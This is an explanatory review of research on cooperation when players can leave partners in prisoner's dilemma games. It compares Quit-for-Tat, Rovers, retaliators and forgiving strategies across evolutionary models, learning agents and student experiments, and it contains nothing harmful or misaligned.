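No population in these simulations settled permanently. In a population of Tit-for-Tat players, unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, and defectors can then invade. Graser and colleagues prove that every cooperative equilibrium is open to this kind of indirect invasion, whether or not players can leave.

Their argument starts from the threat to defect or leave that keeps a population cooperating. While everyone cooperates, nobody has to carry out the threat, so a mutant that can no longer carry it out earns exactly as much as the others. In a population of N players, the descendants of one such mutant take over by chance with probability 1/N, or one in a hundred here, and if they do, a defector can spread.

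Populations of defectors are also open to indirect invasion, so the simulations cycled. Universal defection eventually gave way to cooperation, which later collapsed, usually all the way back to universal defection. Average cooperation therefore depends on how quickly cooperation collapses and how quickly it returns, and the freedom to leave affects both.

### Punishing by leaving and punishing by defecting

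Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that differ only in how they punish. Both defect in the first round with a new partner and cooperate from the second round on. If the partner defects after the first round, players of one strategy (retaliators) defect until outside causes separate the pair, as in grim trigger, and players of the other (leavers) leave.

The table shows the average points per round that each earns in a population shared with staying defectors. It uses the values from Graser and colleagues' example, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8.

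| Cooperators' share of population | Retaliators | Staying defectors among retaliators | Leavers | Staying defectors among leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 1.42 | 0.43 | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| Nearly 100% | 1.60 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 1.33 |

Staying defectors earn more among leavers than among retaliators in every row, because a leaver releases a defector to find another victim, while a retaliator stays with it and gives it nothing after the first exploitation. But whether defectors spread depends on how their payoff compares with the cooperators'. When defectors are very rare, retaliators out-earn them by 1.12 points and leavers by only 0.27. When half the population defects, leavers are ahead by 0.71 and retaliators by 0.48, because leaving sorts players into pairs of the same type. Retaliators must make up 12.5% of the population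 to do better than staying defectors, while leavers need only 5%.

For both strategies, the harmless mutant in an indirect invasion is a tolerant cooperator. Like them, it defects in the first round, but it then cooperates whatever happens and never leaves. The same mutant serves for both because it differs from each only in that it doesn't punish.

If tolerant cooperators have been spreading by luck, staying defectors can start to gain among retaliators only when tolerant cooperators make up more than 58% of the population. Among leavers, the threshold is 11%. Leaving therefore seems a much weaker defence at this point, but the defectors depend on tolerant cooperators and reduce their numbers by succeeding. As tolerant cooperators disappear, the defectors are left facing players who punish them.

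In a very large population of tolerant cooperators and retaliators, invading defectors take over for good only if tolerant cooperators start at more than 87.5% of the population. If the rest are leavers instead of retaliators, even 95% is not enough. Graser and colleagues reach the same conclusion by analyzing the growth equations, and add that failed invasions remove more tolerant cooperators when the rest are leavers. The population must then drift further before the next defector can succeed.

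The advantage depends on how often mutations occur. If they are so rare that tolerant cooperators have taken over completely before a defector appears, no punishers of either kind remain, and the two populations are equally easy to invade. Graser and colleagues calculated the long-run behaviour of a population of 40 with only these four strategies, and found that as mutations became more frequent, the population spent more time with leavers relative to retaliators. The trend reversed only when mutations were so common that selection hardly mattered.

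Leavers also do better than retaliators when the two compete directly. A retaliator with a staying defector earns 0 in every round after the first betrayal. A leaver gets a new partner, which is better whenever a new partnership is worth more than 0 on average. In the example, that is true unless staying defectors make up more than 91% of the matching pool. Beyond that point retaliating earns more than leaving, but cooperation is already shrinking, because cooperators of both kinds average less than 0 and staying defectors never do. Graser and colleagues prove that for every b and δ, and for opening phases of any length, leavers do better than retaliators wherever cooperators are gaining ground.

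### How Rovers open a way out of universal defection

With fixed partners, a population of defectors can become cooperative in two steps. First, a strategy appears that defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Nobody cooperates with it, so it earns 0 like everyone else and can spread by luck. Second, a newcomer who cooperates in the first two rounds loses c in the first round and earns b − c in every later one, which is profitable if δ is above c/b.

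This route remains open when players can leave, but Rovers add another. In a population of defectors, a Rover also earns 0, so Rovers can take over by luck. A newcomer can then appear that defects in the first round, stays, and cooperates from then on if its partner has also stayed. This player would lose c in the second round against a defector who stays, but it loses nothing against Rovers because they leave before it cooperates. When two such newcomers meet, they both stay and earn b − c in each later round.

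Unlike the first route, this one needs no minimum δ to start cooperation, but that cooperation can withstand later cheats only if δ is above c/b. Rovers exploit cooperators where cooperation is common, but they protect the first players to cooperate where nobody else does.

In simulations by Graser and colleagues at δ = 0.9 and a range of benefits, populations got out of universal defection faster on average when players could leave. They do not estimate how much of the 42% comes from faster escapes and how much from more durable cooperation.

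Graser and colleagues' model also leaves out several features of real partnerships. Each player has exactly one partner at a time, never makes a mistake, and is equally likely to meet anyone in the pool. The researchers expect that information about strangers would make choosing partners even more effective, and that being able to keep several partners might too.

### Leaving for a fixed payoff

A player who quits may have no new partner to go to. In the late 1950s, everyone in the Chinese countryside had to belong to a people's commune, and between 1958 and 1962 the country suffered one of the worst famines in history. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that the loss of the right to leave had removed a deterrent to free riding. Other economists dispute this. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) starts from the commune case and presents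 a model in which a player who exits lives on a small fixed payoff, much as a farmer might live on a private plot.

In their game, two cooperators each get 1. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T, between 1 and 2, and the cooperator gets 0. Two defectors each get 0. An exiter gets ε, less than 1, whoever the partner is, and the partner gets 0.

If players meet at random for a single round, everyone ends up exiting, however small the payoff ε for exiting is. Defectors do better than cooperators and replace most of them. Once few cooperators are left to exploit, defectors earn less than ε, and exiters replace them. A lone cooperator among exiters earns 0, so cooperation cannot come back. Here the option to exit eliminates defection without helping cooperation.

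The outcome changes when partners play repeatedly and cooperators use Tit-for-Tat. Universal defection is still unstable, because exiting gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. Universal cooperation can last if the chance that the game ends after each round is below 1/T, but a population of exiters can last too. When only cooperators and exiters remain, cooperators win if they make up more than a fraction ε of the population.

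Reputation has the same effect as repetition in this model if players know a partner's reputation with probability above (T − 1)/T. Shen and colleagues conclude that exit helps a randomly mixing population only when some other mechanism already makes cooperation possible.

They then put the players on a square grid, where each plays single rounds with four neighbours and tends to copy neighbours who earn more. If ε is above about 0.52, exiters take over. If ε is zero or negative, the exit option makes no difference, and defectors take over unless T is below about 1.04. For values of ε in between, cooperators, defectors and exiters usually all survive. Defectors replace cooperators, exiters replace defectors, and cooperators replace exiters, as in rock-paper-scissors.

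Only a small range of ε leads to full cooperation. When the temptation to defect, T, is 1.4, that range is about 0.49 to 0.52. It is widest when T is greatest, and above T = 1.9 cooperators can take over from ε of about 0.30 upwards. Strong temptation helps exiters more than defectors, and if exiters eliminate the defectors while a few cooperators survive, those cooperators can take over the grid.

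The results depend on the network. When Shen and colleagues rewired almost all the links at random, the rock-paper-scissors cycles grew from local fluctuations into swings across the whole population. For T = 1.4 and an exit payoff ε between about 0.30 and 0.35, these swings wiped out the exiters and defectors then took over, even though such a high exit payoff should have favoured exiting.

In scale-free networks, where a few players have far more links than the rest, cooperation stayed high at T = 2 until ε reached about 0.48. The best-connected players mostly cooperated, and players with few links switched between defecting and exiting. Shen and colleagues say that exit rights "are certainly not a panacea".

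Whether exit raises cooperation in such games can also depend on how researchers count cooperation. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given the option to exit mostly used it instead of defecting. Cooperation rose as a share of the games they played but fell as a share of all their choices, including exits. Graser and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because a player who leaves goes straight into another game.

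Their results are therefore consistent with those of Shen and colleagues. A player who leaves for a stranger can build a new cooperative partnership, and sorting in the matching pool helps them do so. In Shen and colleagues' model, a player who exits gets the same payoff whatever the population is like, so exiting can weaken defectors but can also replace cooperation.

### Agents that learn when to leave

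In evolutionary models, a player keeps its strategy until a copy or a mutation replaces it, but computer scientists have also studied agents that learn from experience. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let 20 such agents play 20 rounds at a time, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, an agent decided whether to keep its partner, and then whether to cooperate. It estimated the total reward each choice led to, updated its estimates after every result, and usually made the choice with the highest estimate.

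The agents first learned to defect. Within about 3,000 episodes of 20 rounds, many had learned to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, which is Quit-for-Tat's rule for leaving, while others had learned always to stay. Most agents still defected in the game. Cooperation grew only after these rules for choosing partners had spread, reaching nearly 80% at 100,000 episodes and levelling off at around 85% in longer runs. When the computer paired agents at random every round, defection took over quickly.

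Leung and Turrini argue that the leaving rule is easier to learn than Tit-for-Tat because an agent loses nothing by leaving a defector. Their model also protected cooperators by letting each agent see its new partner's last move, even if that move had been against somebody else. A Tit-for-Tat agent could therefore defect at once on a Rover that had just defected on another agent. Graser and colleagues' players had no such information.

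Leung, Turrini and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, tested how much agents' information about each other matters. Agents chose their partners, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. When agents remembered only what others had last done to them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40% when the chosen agent also learned from the encounter whom to choose in future, but exploitation remained common.

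The researchers then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both moves. In a population of 30, more than 90% of games now ended in mutual cooperation. Agents also chose about four different partners per episode on average, up from 1.5 when they had only their own experience. In a population of 50, the rate of mutual cooperation was about 85% with one observer and above 90% with two.

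In this model, a cooperator cannot avoid a defector who chooses it as a partner, whereas a Quit-for-Tat player can at least leave after one round. The failure of direct experience here therefore does not show that players generally need information about strangers.

A mathematical analysis by Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, suggests that learning agents may also fail to cooperate because they start out too similar. Each agent in the model cooperates with some probability and gradually adjusts it towards whatever has earned higher payoffs. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the average agent drifts towards defection. If pairs stay together only after mutual cooperation, cooperation can increase, but only if the agents differ enough at the start. When each learning episode has two rounds, b times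 the variance of their cooperation probabilities must exceed 2c.

An agent gains from keeping a good partner only if the alternative is worse. In a population where everyone cooperates equally often, a new partner is as good as the old one, so cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c without improving its prospects. Keeping pairs of defectors together and separating everyone else gave exactly the same benefit over two rounds, because a defector then risks staying with another defector while a cooperator gets a new partner. The benefit shrinks as the agents learn and become more alike, and in this analysis average behaviour never reaches full cooperation.

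## When is it better to stay or forgive than to leave?

Quit-for-Tat players leave after one defection, whatever its cause. This works well if every defection is deliberate, but players who mean to cooperate sometimes fail to, and leaving them ends a good partnership.

### What mistakes do to Quit-for-Tat

Suppose a player who means to cooperate defects by mistake 5% of the time. Two Quit-for-Tat players then both cooperate in 0.95² ≈ 90% of their rounds. If δ = 0.9, the chance that they are still together after a round falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.81, so their partnership lasts 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 rounds on average instead of 10.

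Shorter partnerships put more cooperators back in the matching pool, which helps Rovers. With b = 3 and c = 1, Quit-for-Tat's share of the stable mix falls from 91% to 78%, and it needs 22% of the population to spread, up from 9%. A cooperator who leaves over a mistake enters a pool in which 48% of players are Rovers. The average payoff falls from 1.82 points a round to 1.48. If players made mistakes more than about 9% of the time, cooperating pairs would last less than four rounds, and Quit-for-Tat would die out.

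Instead of leaving after a defection, a cooperator could forgive it or stay and retaliate. Forgiving a Rover loses no points, because the Rover has already left, so the choice matters only with defectors who stay. The next table compares four rules when half the pool are cooperators using the same rule and half are defectors who stay. It includes only cooperators' mistakes. The last two columns give the cooperator's average points per round when finding a new partner is immediate and when it takes one round.

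| Cooperator's rule | Rounds with a cooperator | Rounds with a staying defector | Points, no search | Points, one-round search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave after one defection (Quit-for-Tat) | 5.3 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Leave after two defections in a row | 9.6 | 1.9 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| Leave if the partner defects in the first round, and later only after two in a row | 8.8 | 1 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| Stay and retaliate (Tit-for-Tat) | 10 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

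If new partners are available immediately, forgiving one defection gains nothing overall, because it nearly doubles the length of both good and bad partnerships. When finding a new partner takes a round, forgiving does better because forgivers search less often.

The best rule in the table is strict with strangers and lenient with established partners. In this pool, less than 5% of strangers' first-round defections are mistakes. A partner who has already cooperated can't be a staying defector, so any later defection must be a mistake. A more cunning partner could exploit this rule by alternating between cooperating and defecting, never defecting twice in a row. That partner would average about 2.4 points a round and the victim about 0.5.

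Tit-for-Tat does badly because it stays with defectors and because two Tit-for-Tat players copy each other's mistakes, earning 1.3 points a round instead of the 1.9 they would earn by forgiving those mistakes. In this pool, it does better than Quit-for-Tat only if finding a new partner takes more than about 18 rounds. Retaliating does have one advantage. In simulations without mistakes, Thompson and colleagues found that Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperators together eliminated staying defectors if matches lasted more than 20 games. When Quit-for-Tat replaced Tit-for-Tat, some staying defectors survived however long the matches were.

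### Walking away in space

Searching takes time when players have to move to find each other. The psychologist Athena Aktipis studied this in a 2004 model, which *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis 2015) describes. Two players who meet play a prisoner's dilemma until one of them leaves or something else separates them. A Walk Away player always cooperates but moves to another location if its partner defects, so its rule is a spatial version of Quit-for-Tat.

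Walk Away outscored Tit-for-Tat and every other strategy in the simulation. It could also invade a population of defectors starting with fewer cooperators than Tit-for-Tat needed, according to Aktipis's *How to Walk Away*. Defectors kept losing their partners and spent more time alone.

As in Enquist and Leimar's model, defectors did better than cooperators only when searching for a new partner reduced payoffs only slightly. Enquist and Leimar concluded that mobility limits cooperation. Aktipis suggests they reached this conclusion partly because partnerships in their model also ended at a maximum length, while Walk Away pairs had no such limit.

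A long search for a new partner hurts defectors, but it also means cooperators lose more by leaving. Premo and Brown (2019) found in *The opportunity cost of walking away in the spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* that Walk Away cooperators did worse as the population became sparser and as mistakes became more common. They attribute this to the opportunity cost of leaving, which is what a player gives up by ending a partnership with someone who only made a mistake.

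They also compared Walk Away players with naive cooperators, who never respond to defection. Naive cooperators regularly won in direct competition, which earlier studies had not found. The 5% example shows how this can happen. In a population with no defectors, naive cooperators stay together for ten rounds on average and Quit-for-Tat players for 5.3. If each search takes one round, naive cooperators average 1.73 points a round and Quit-for-Tat players 1.60. If it takes five rounds, the averages fall to 1.27 and 0.98.

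Naive cooperators have no defence once a defector finds them, but in a sparse population defectors find few of them. According to Premo and Brown, the strength of naive cooperators is their lasting partnerships, scattered over a wide area. When offspring settled close to their parents, naive cooperators lost this protection and cooperation was harder to establish. Walk Away players could also help naive cooperators succeed.

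### Keeping a few established partners

Players who can remember each other can also return to a partner after an interruption. *Friendship, cliquishness, and the emergence of cooperation* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2006) models players who can each remember up to three partners. In every round, players first try to pair with a remembered partner who also remembers them, and everyone left over pairs at random.

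A player remembers one number for each partner and updates it after each game:

new preference = d × old preference + (1 − d) × latest payoff,

where the payoff is a fraction of the highest possible payoff, d is the weight on the past, and a stranger starts at zero. The player forgets any partner whose number falls below a threshold t. A third quantity, cliquishness, is the chance of defecting on a stranger when the player already has three partners. A player with fewer than three always means to cooperate with strangers. All three quantities can evolve, and players can also mutate into unconditional defectors and back.

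Quit-for-Tat is the case in which d is 0, t is high and cliquishness is 0. Hruschka and Henrich compared it with a strategy they call a cliquer, which has d = 0.5, t = 0.15 and cliquishness of 1. If the benefit is twice the cost, their scoring gives 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0 for being cheated. A cliquer never remembers a stranger who cheats it in their first game. After one game of mutual cooperation, its preference for the partner is 0.33. One defection halves this to 0.17, which is still above the threshold t, and a second reduces it to 0.08, so the cliquer drops the partner. After four or more cooperative games, it drops a partner only after three defections in a row. The cliquer therefore behaves much like the best rule in the table above, but becomes more forgiving as a partnership gets longer.

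When players made no mistakes, Quit-for-Tat replaced a population of defectors in all ten runs, even when it started with 4 of the 400 players. When players did the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time, defectors wiped out Quit-for-Tat. Cliquers could take over despite the same rate of mistakes, starting with as few as 8 of 400 players.

Quit-for-Tat does worse here than in the calculation at the start of the section, where it survived with the same rate of mistakes. One likely reason is that, in Hruschka and Henrich's model, selection acts after every game and depends mostly on recent payoffs, so a cooperator whom strangers have just cheated is among the most likely to die.

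When the researchers let strategies evolve freely, with a benefit twice the cost and a 5% rate of mistakes, cooperative strategies made up 81% of the population on average. These strategies had a low threshold, 0.10, and a high cliquishness, 0.85. Most of the shift towards forgiveness occurred as the rate of mistakes rose from zero to 1%. With no mistakes, selection favoured strategies that gave little weight to the past, as Quit-for-Tat does.

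Unlike players who start every partnership with a trust-building phase, cliquers defect on strangers only when they already have enough partners. This protects them from defectors in the random pool and lets them exploit anyone there who cooperates with strangers. A Rover among cliquers finds few players who cooperate with strangers. In one simulation, a partnership's chance of ending was about 11% after two games and fell to about 4% per game after ten. Cooperators changed partners often at first and rarely once they had found good ones.

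Hruschka and Henrich also tested defectors who built up partnerships as cliquers do but sometimes defected on their partners. Cliquers still made up 86% to 97% of the population, except when the benefit of cooperating was no greater than its cost. The researchers acknowledge that a better-designed part-time defector might succeed.

How many partners a player needs to remember depends on how often those partners are available. When a player failed to meet a given partner 5% of the time, remembering two partners was only slightly better than remembering one. When the failure rate was 70%, cooperators needed to be able to remember at least three. With one partner, they would end up in the random pool at least 70% of the time, but with three, the chance of missing them all would fall to 0.7³ = 34%.

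### Choosing, refusing and the size of the population

Refusing a known cheat works best where everyone soon meets everyone else. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, 1996) models 30 players who choose partners by the payoff they expect from each. The possible payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and every player starts by expecting 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, from everyone. In each round, a player makes an offer to the player from whom it expects the most, and refuses offers from anyone from whom it expects less than 1.6 points. After each game or refused offer, the player's new expectation is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the payoff just received.

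A cooperator cheated once still expects 2.1 points (0.7 × 3) from that partner and will play them again. A second defection lowers the expectation to 1.47, and the cooperator refuses. Two players who keep defecting on each other stop after four games. Ashlock and colleagues call a player who finds nobody acceptable and has no acceptable offers a wallflower. Wallflowers earn 1.6 points for sitting out.

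These rules make defecting unprofitable in a group of 30. A lone defector can cheat each of the other 29 players twice, or 58 times. Others refuse most of its remaining offers in the 150-round generation, and it gets 1 point for each refusal. It averages at most about 2.5 points per payoff, while the cooperators average close to 3. In a population of several hundred, the defector would not run out of new victims in 150 rounds and would average more than 3. Ashlock and colleagues did not simulate this case. Drawing on Dugatkin and Wilson's point that defectors can escape punishment by roving in large populations, they chose a small population in which defectors risk isolation.

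In one set of simulations where players could choose and refuse partners, most populations became fully cooperative. In most of the others, players came to defect about once on each partner and then cooperate. With random partners, many populations never reached full cooperation, and average payoffs were lower. The benefit of choosing partners depended on players tolerating some defection. When the weight on past expectations fell from 0.7 to 0.4, cooperators refused a partner for good after one defection, and some populations ended up with nobody playing anybody.

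These isolated populations disappeared when Ashlock and colleagues doubled the number of players to 60 and gave them more rounds to meet. The researchers had predicted this because a random starting population of 30 contained on average only about 1.5 strategies that would cooperate fully with a copy of themselves, and a lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with. A population of 60 contained about three.

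When players' tolerance could evolve, they typically came to refuse a partner after a single defection. Players in this model make no mistakes, so they lose little by refusing a cheat. Even so, these populations earned less on average than those with the fixed, more tolerant setting, partly because more of them ended in isolation.

A larger population therefore has opposite effects in different models. It gives defectors more victims, but it gives rare cooperators a better chance of finding each other. In Hruschka and Henrich's simulations, raising the population from 100 to 400 helped cooperators, and further increases up to 2,000 made almost no difference. They attribute the improvement to chance playing a smaller role. Their cooperators don't depend on a defector running out of victims, because they spend most of their time with a few partners they already know.

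### Leaving a group or a place

A player in a group can't leave one defector without also leaving the cooperators. Aktipis's second model, in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011), applies Walk Away to groups that produce a public good. Only cooperators invest in it, but everyone in the group shares the return equally. Each player has a threshold for the share of cooperators in its group. If the share falls below that threshold, the player leaves and moves at random until it meets another group.

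Cooperators did better than defectors under most conditions, provided that they left groups in which more than half the members were defectors. At first there were many small, short-lived groups, and players moved often. As cooperation spread, the groups became larger and more stable, and few players moved. The players who demanded the most cooperation moved most at the beginning and least at the end, because by then they were in groups that satisfied them.

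Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues (2021) seem to contradict this in *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks*, concluding that cooperators may do best by being slow to leave. They modelled a network of places, each with its own mixture of cooperators and defectors who meet at random. Defectors move at a constant rate. Cooperators leave after defectors cheat them α times in a row, so their rate of leaving is the local share of defectors raised to the power α.

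Cooperators benefit from moving only if some places become havens with more cooperators than the others. Adding a cooperator to a place adds a player who might leave, but lowers everyone else's chance of being cheated. Let α be the number of defections in a row after which a cooperator leaves. The total number of cooperators leaving falls only if α times the cooperators' share of that place is greater than 1, which is impossible if they leave after one defection. In the main example, cooperators make up 47% of each place before havens form, so havens can form only if cooperators wait for at least three defections in a row before leaving.

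Forgiveness helps because it makes cooperators respond more sharply to differences between places. If defectors make up 60% of one place and 40% of another, cooperators who leave after one defection leave the first place 1.5 times as fast as the second, while those who leave after ten in a row leave it 58 times as fast. Havens still formed only when movement between places was fast enough. In the example with α = 3, both places ended up with the same mixture when movement was slower, but one gained a majority of cooperators when it was faster. Across 20 million combinations of settings, havens formed at lower rates of movement when cooperators were more forgiving.

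This result does not apply directly to Quit-for-Tat, because Fahimipour and colleagues use the snowdrift game. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each prefer the other to shovel, but either would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, so cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. Fahimipour and colleagues prove that havens of this kind cannot form in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators and defectors can't coexist stably within a single place.

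The conflict with Aktipis's model is also smaller than it looks. A player with a threshold responds very sharply to a group's make-up, staying if the group is just above the threshold and leaving if it is just below. A player who reacts to a single defection has much less information about the group, since defections occasionally happen even in good groups.

### How likely does a mistake have to be?

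A player whose partner has defected must decide whether to leave or give the partner one more round. The better choice depends on the chance m that the defection was a mistake, and on what the player would earn elsewhere. Let g be the average payoff per round for a player who leaves after every defection, counting the time spent searching.

With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and 5% mistakes, a forgiven cooperator who only made a mistake is worth 1.9 points a round for another 6.5 rounds on average. The partner in this example is a Quit-for-Tat player, who will still leave if the forgiving player makes a mistake. A staying defector will defect again, which costs 0.95 points on average and uses up a round that could have earned g elsewhere. Forgiving once is worthwhile when

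6.5m(1.9 − g) > (1 − m)(0.95 + g).

The table gives the smallest m that satisfies this condition, for different pools and search times.

| Cooperators' share of the pool | No search | One-round search | Five-round search | Chance that a stranger's first defection is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 51% | 22% | 31% |
| 50% | 45% | 28% | 15% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 1% |

Forgiveness is more attractive when new partners take longer to find or are less likely to cooperate, because the player has less to gain by leaving. But when a smaller share of potential partners cooperate, a stranger's defection is also more likely to be deliberate. With strangers, this second effect outweighs the first, so a cooperator should leave a stranger who defects unless nearly everyone cooperates and new partners take a long time to find.

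A defection by a partner who has cooperated before is worth forgiving in every cell of the table, because in this example only a mistake could explain it. If some defectors cooperate at first to gain trust, m, the chance that the defection was a mistake, is lower, and the table gives the value it must exceed for forgiving to be worthwhile. With half the pool cooperating, that value is 28% if finding a new partner takes one round and 45% if new partners are available immediately.

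## Do people in experiments leave defectors, and do defectors rove?

In experiments, people leave defectors more often than they leave cooperators, but much less reliably than Quit-for-Tat players would. Roving is harder to find. Even in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where students met anonymous partners, only about a third of those who defected on a cooperator then left. In other experiments, the results depend largely on what players earn without a partner and what they can learn about strangers.

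### Fourteen students choosing partners

Scholz and Ahn tested Quit-for-Tat with 168 students in twelve groups of 14. In each of 20 periods, students proposed partnerships without seeing anyone else's proposals, and two students became partners if each had proposed to the other. They could cooperate with some partners and defect on others. The payoffs came from the Quit-for-Tat model, in which mutual cooperation is worth 75 points and mutual defection 25, and nobody gains from having more than ten cooperative partners or more than four defecting ones.

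In four of the groups, students knew only what had happened in their own games. In another four they could ask their current partners to recommend other players, and in the last four they could post recommendations on a central board.

To see whether cooperators and defectors separated, Scholz and Ahn used a computer program to divide each group in two based on who had played whom in periods 8 to 17, without regard to whether students had cooperated. The division was statistically significant in all but two groups, both of which had a central board.

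Among the cooperators, mutual cooperation was ten times as common as mutual defection. Among the other half, whom the researchers call defectors, mutual defection was more than three times as common as mutual cooperation. The next table compares the students' behaviour in the first five periods with three fixed strategies.

| Players | Cooperated with a new partner | Proposed again after the partner cooperated | Proposed again after the partner defected | Points over 20 periods |
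|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit-for-Tat | 100% | 100% | 0% | – |
| Staying defector | 0% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Students in cooperators' groups | 62% | 93% | 59% | 4,101 |
| Students in defectors' groups | 28% | 86% | 75% | 2,694 |
| Top quarter of earners | 80% | 95% | 46% | 5,132 |
| Bottom quarter of earners | 24% | 79% | 65% | 2,123 |

Mutual cooperation continued into the next period with probability 0.85 and mutual defection with probability 0.5. At those rates, a cooperating pair lasts nearly seven periods on average and a defecting pair two. Defectors who stay would have kept their partnerships with each other, since each partnership was worth 25 points a period.

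Recommendations between partners helped the cooperators, who earned 5,116 points when they could ask partners for advice, 3,969 with only their own experience to go on, and 3,219 with the central board. Scholz and Ahn say the board failed because students did not get everybody to contribute to it. Defectors earned between 2,389 and 2,935 points in all three conditions.

Everyone knew that the game would end after period 20, and cooperation fell in the last few periods, even among the cooperators. The students had therefore cooperated partly because they expected to gain from it later.

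### Did the defectors rove?

Scholz and Ahn conclude that the least successful students behaved more like roving defectors than like staying defectors. They base this on the lowest-earning defectors, a group of six. Staying defectors would each have settled with four other defectors and stopped looking for partners. These six kept proposing to new partners throughout, and until the final periods they each proposed to fewer than two known defectors on average.

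Unlike a Rover, the roving defector in this comparison goes back to any partner who keeps cooperating, as does the type Izquierdo and colleagues label DSL. Across all the defectors' groups, students proposed again to 86% of the partners who had just cooperated with them and to 75% of those who had just defected. On both measures, the average defector was much closer to a staying defector than to a Rover.

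Students had little reason to rove in this game. They could look for new victims without dropping the old ones, and they still earned 25 points a period from a victim who began to defect in return.

The supply of available partners changed much as the theory predicts. Students in the two highest-earning groups proposed to about half of the available strangers in the first three periods, but only about a tenth in periods 15 to 17. Students in the two lowest-earning groups kept looking for new partners, but their chance of cooperating with one fell from about 30% to less than 5%.

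### How closely did successful players follow Quit-for-Tat?

The highest earner in each of the three conditions played almost exactly Quit-for-Tat. Two cooperated in every game of the first five periods and never went back to a defector. The third cooperated with 82% of new partners and proposed again to 17% of defectors. The three earned 6,670 points on average, compared with 3,420 for all students.

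The fit is looser for other successful students. The top quarter of earners proposed again to nearly half of the partners who had defected on them, and cooperated in 32% of the games that followed. They differed from the bottom quarter mainly in how often they cooperated, both with strangers and with partners who had already cooperated. They searched for new partners only slightly more than the bottom quarter did.

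Scholz and Ahn tried to separate these effects statistically. They scored each student from 0 to 1 on cooperating, searching and returning to defectors in the first five periods, and used the scores to predict total earnings. Cooperating was the strongest predictor. Returning to defectors raised the earnings of students with cooperation scores below about 0.3 and lowered the earnings of those with higher scores. They estimated that a fully cooperative student who always returned to defectors would earn about 1,200 points less than one who never did.

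Scholz and Ahn then put students in a broad Quit-for-Tat category if they scored above one half for cooperating and below one half for returning to defectors. The 46 students in this category did not earn significantly more than the others once the separate scores were taken into account. Within the category, students who searched more and returned to defectors less earned more. Scholz and Ahn think the category was too broad to show the full advantage of Quit-for-Tat. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which cooperating early matters a great deal and being strict about leaving defectors matters mainly for the most cooperative players.

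The students chose their own strategies, so luck may explain some of the pattern. A student who happened to meet cooperators early had good reason to keep cooperating and would have earned more anyway. The statistical model controls for this by including the share of new partners who cooperated in the first three periods. A student whose new partners had all cooperated could expect to earn about 1,160 points more than one whose new partners had all defected, nearly half the estimated effect of the student's own cooperation.

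Even in the most successful group of cooperators, members stopped at six or seven partners each, although ten would have paid best. Scholz and Ahn attribute this to the growing risk of meeting a defector. But the group had only eight members, so no one could have more than seven partners within it.

### Who chooses to play at all?

Quit-for-Tat sorts players by letting cooperators leave after a bad experience. Orbell and Dawes (1991), in *A "Cognitive Miser" Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, proposed that sorting can begin before anyone has played. They suggested that people guess what a stranger will do from their own intentions, so cooperators expect cooperation and offer to play, while defectors expect defection and stay out.

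An example in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows how this could help cooperators. Suppose half the players intend to cooperate, strangers meet once, and staying out earns 0 points. If everyone has to play, cooperators average 0.5 points and defectors 1.5. Now suppose cooperators are willing to play 90% of the time and defectors 40%, and a game takes place only if both players are willing. Cooperators then average 0.63 points per meeting and defectors 0.54, even though no cooperator can recognise a defector.

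Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, reported that intending cooperators in laboratory experiments did better relative to defectors when people could choose whether to enter a game. This was because they were more willing to play; they showed no ability to spot defectors. Total earnings were also higher with the choice. This can happen if mutual defection leaves both players worse off than not playing. It would not happen in the donation game example, where no pair of moves lowers the players' combined score and every game avoided is a missed chance of gain.

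If people can refuse to play, an experiment does not show what those who refused would have done. Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, dealt with this by including a version in which a game took place if either player wanted it. Players who had chosen to stay out, but whose partners insisted on playing, defected 81% of the time, compared with 24% for players who had chosen to enter.

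Seven students took part in each session, and each played with the other six separately and at the same time. The same pairs met for ten periods, then the students got new identities and began again, ten times in all. If both players cooperated, each gained 5 points, and if both defected, each lost 1. If only one defected, the defector gained 7 and the cooperator lost 6. Staying out earned 0, so having no partner was better than having one who defected.

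In Scholz and Ahn's experiment, by contrast, cooperators and defectors both proposed to play with a little over 40% of the strangers available to them. The payoffs can explain the difference. Students earned 25 points from mutual defection and nothing without a partner, so even those who expected their partner to defect had reason to play.

Hauk and Nagel also recorded how often a player tried to stay out of the next game with the same partner:

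| Result of the last game | Chance of trying to stay out of the next one |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2% |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 48% |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 49% |
| Both defected | 68% |

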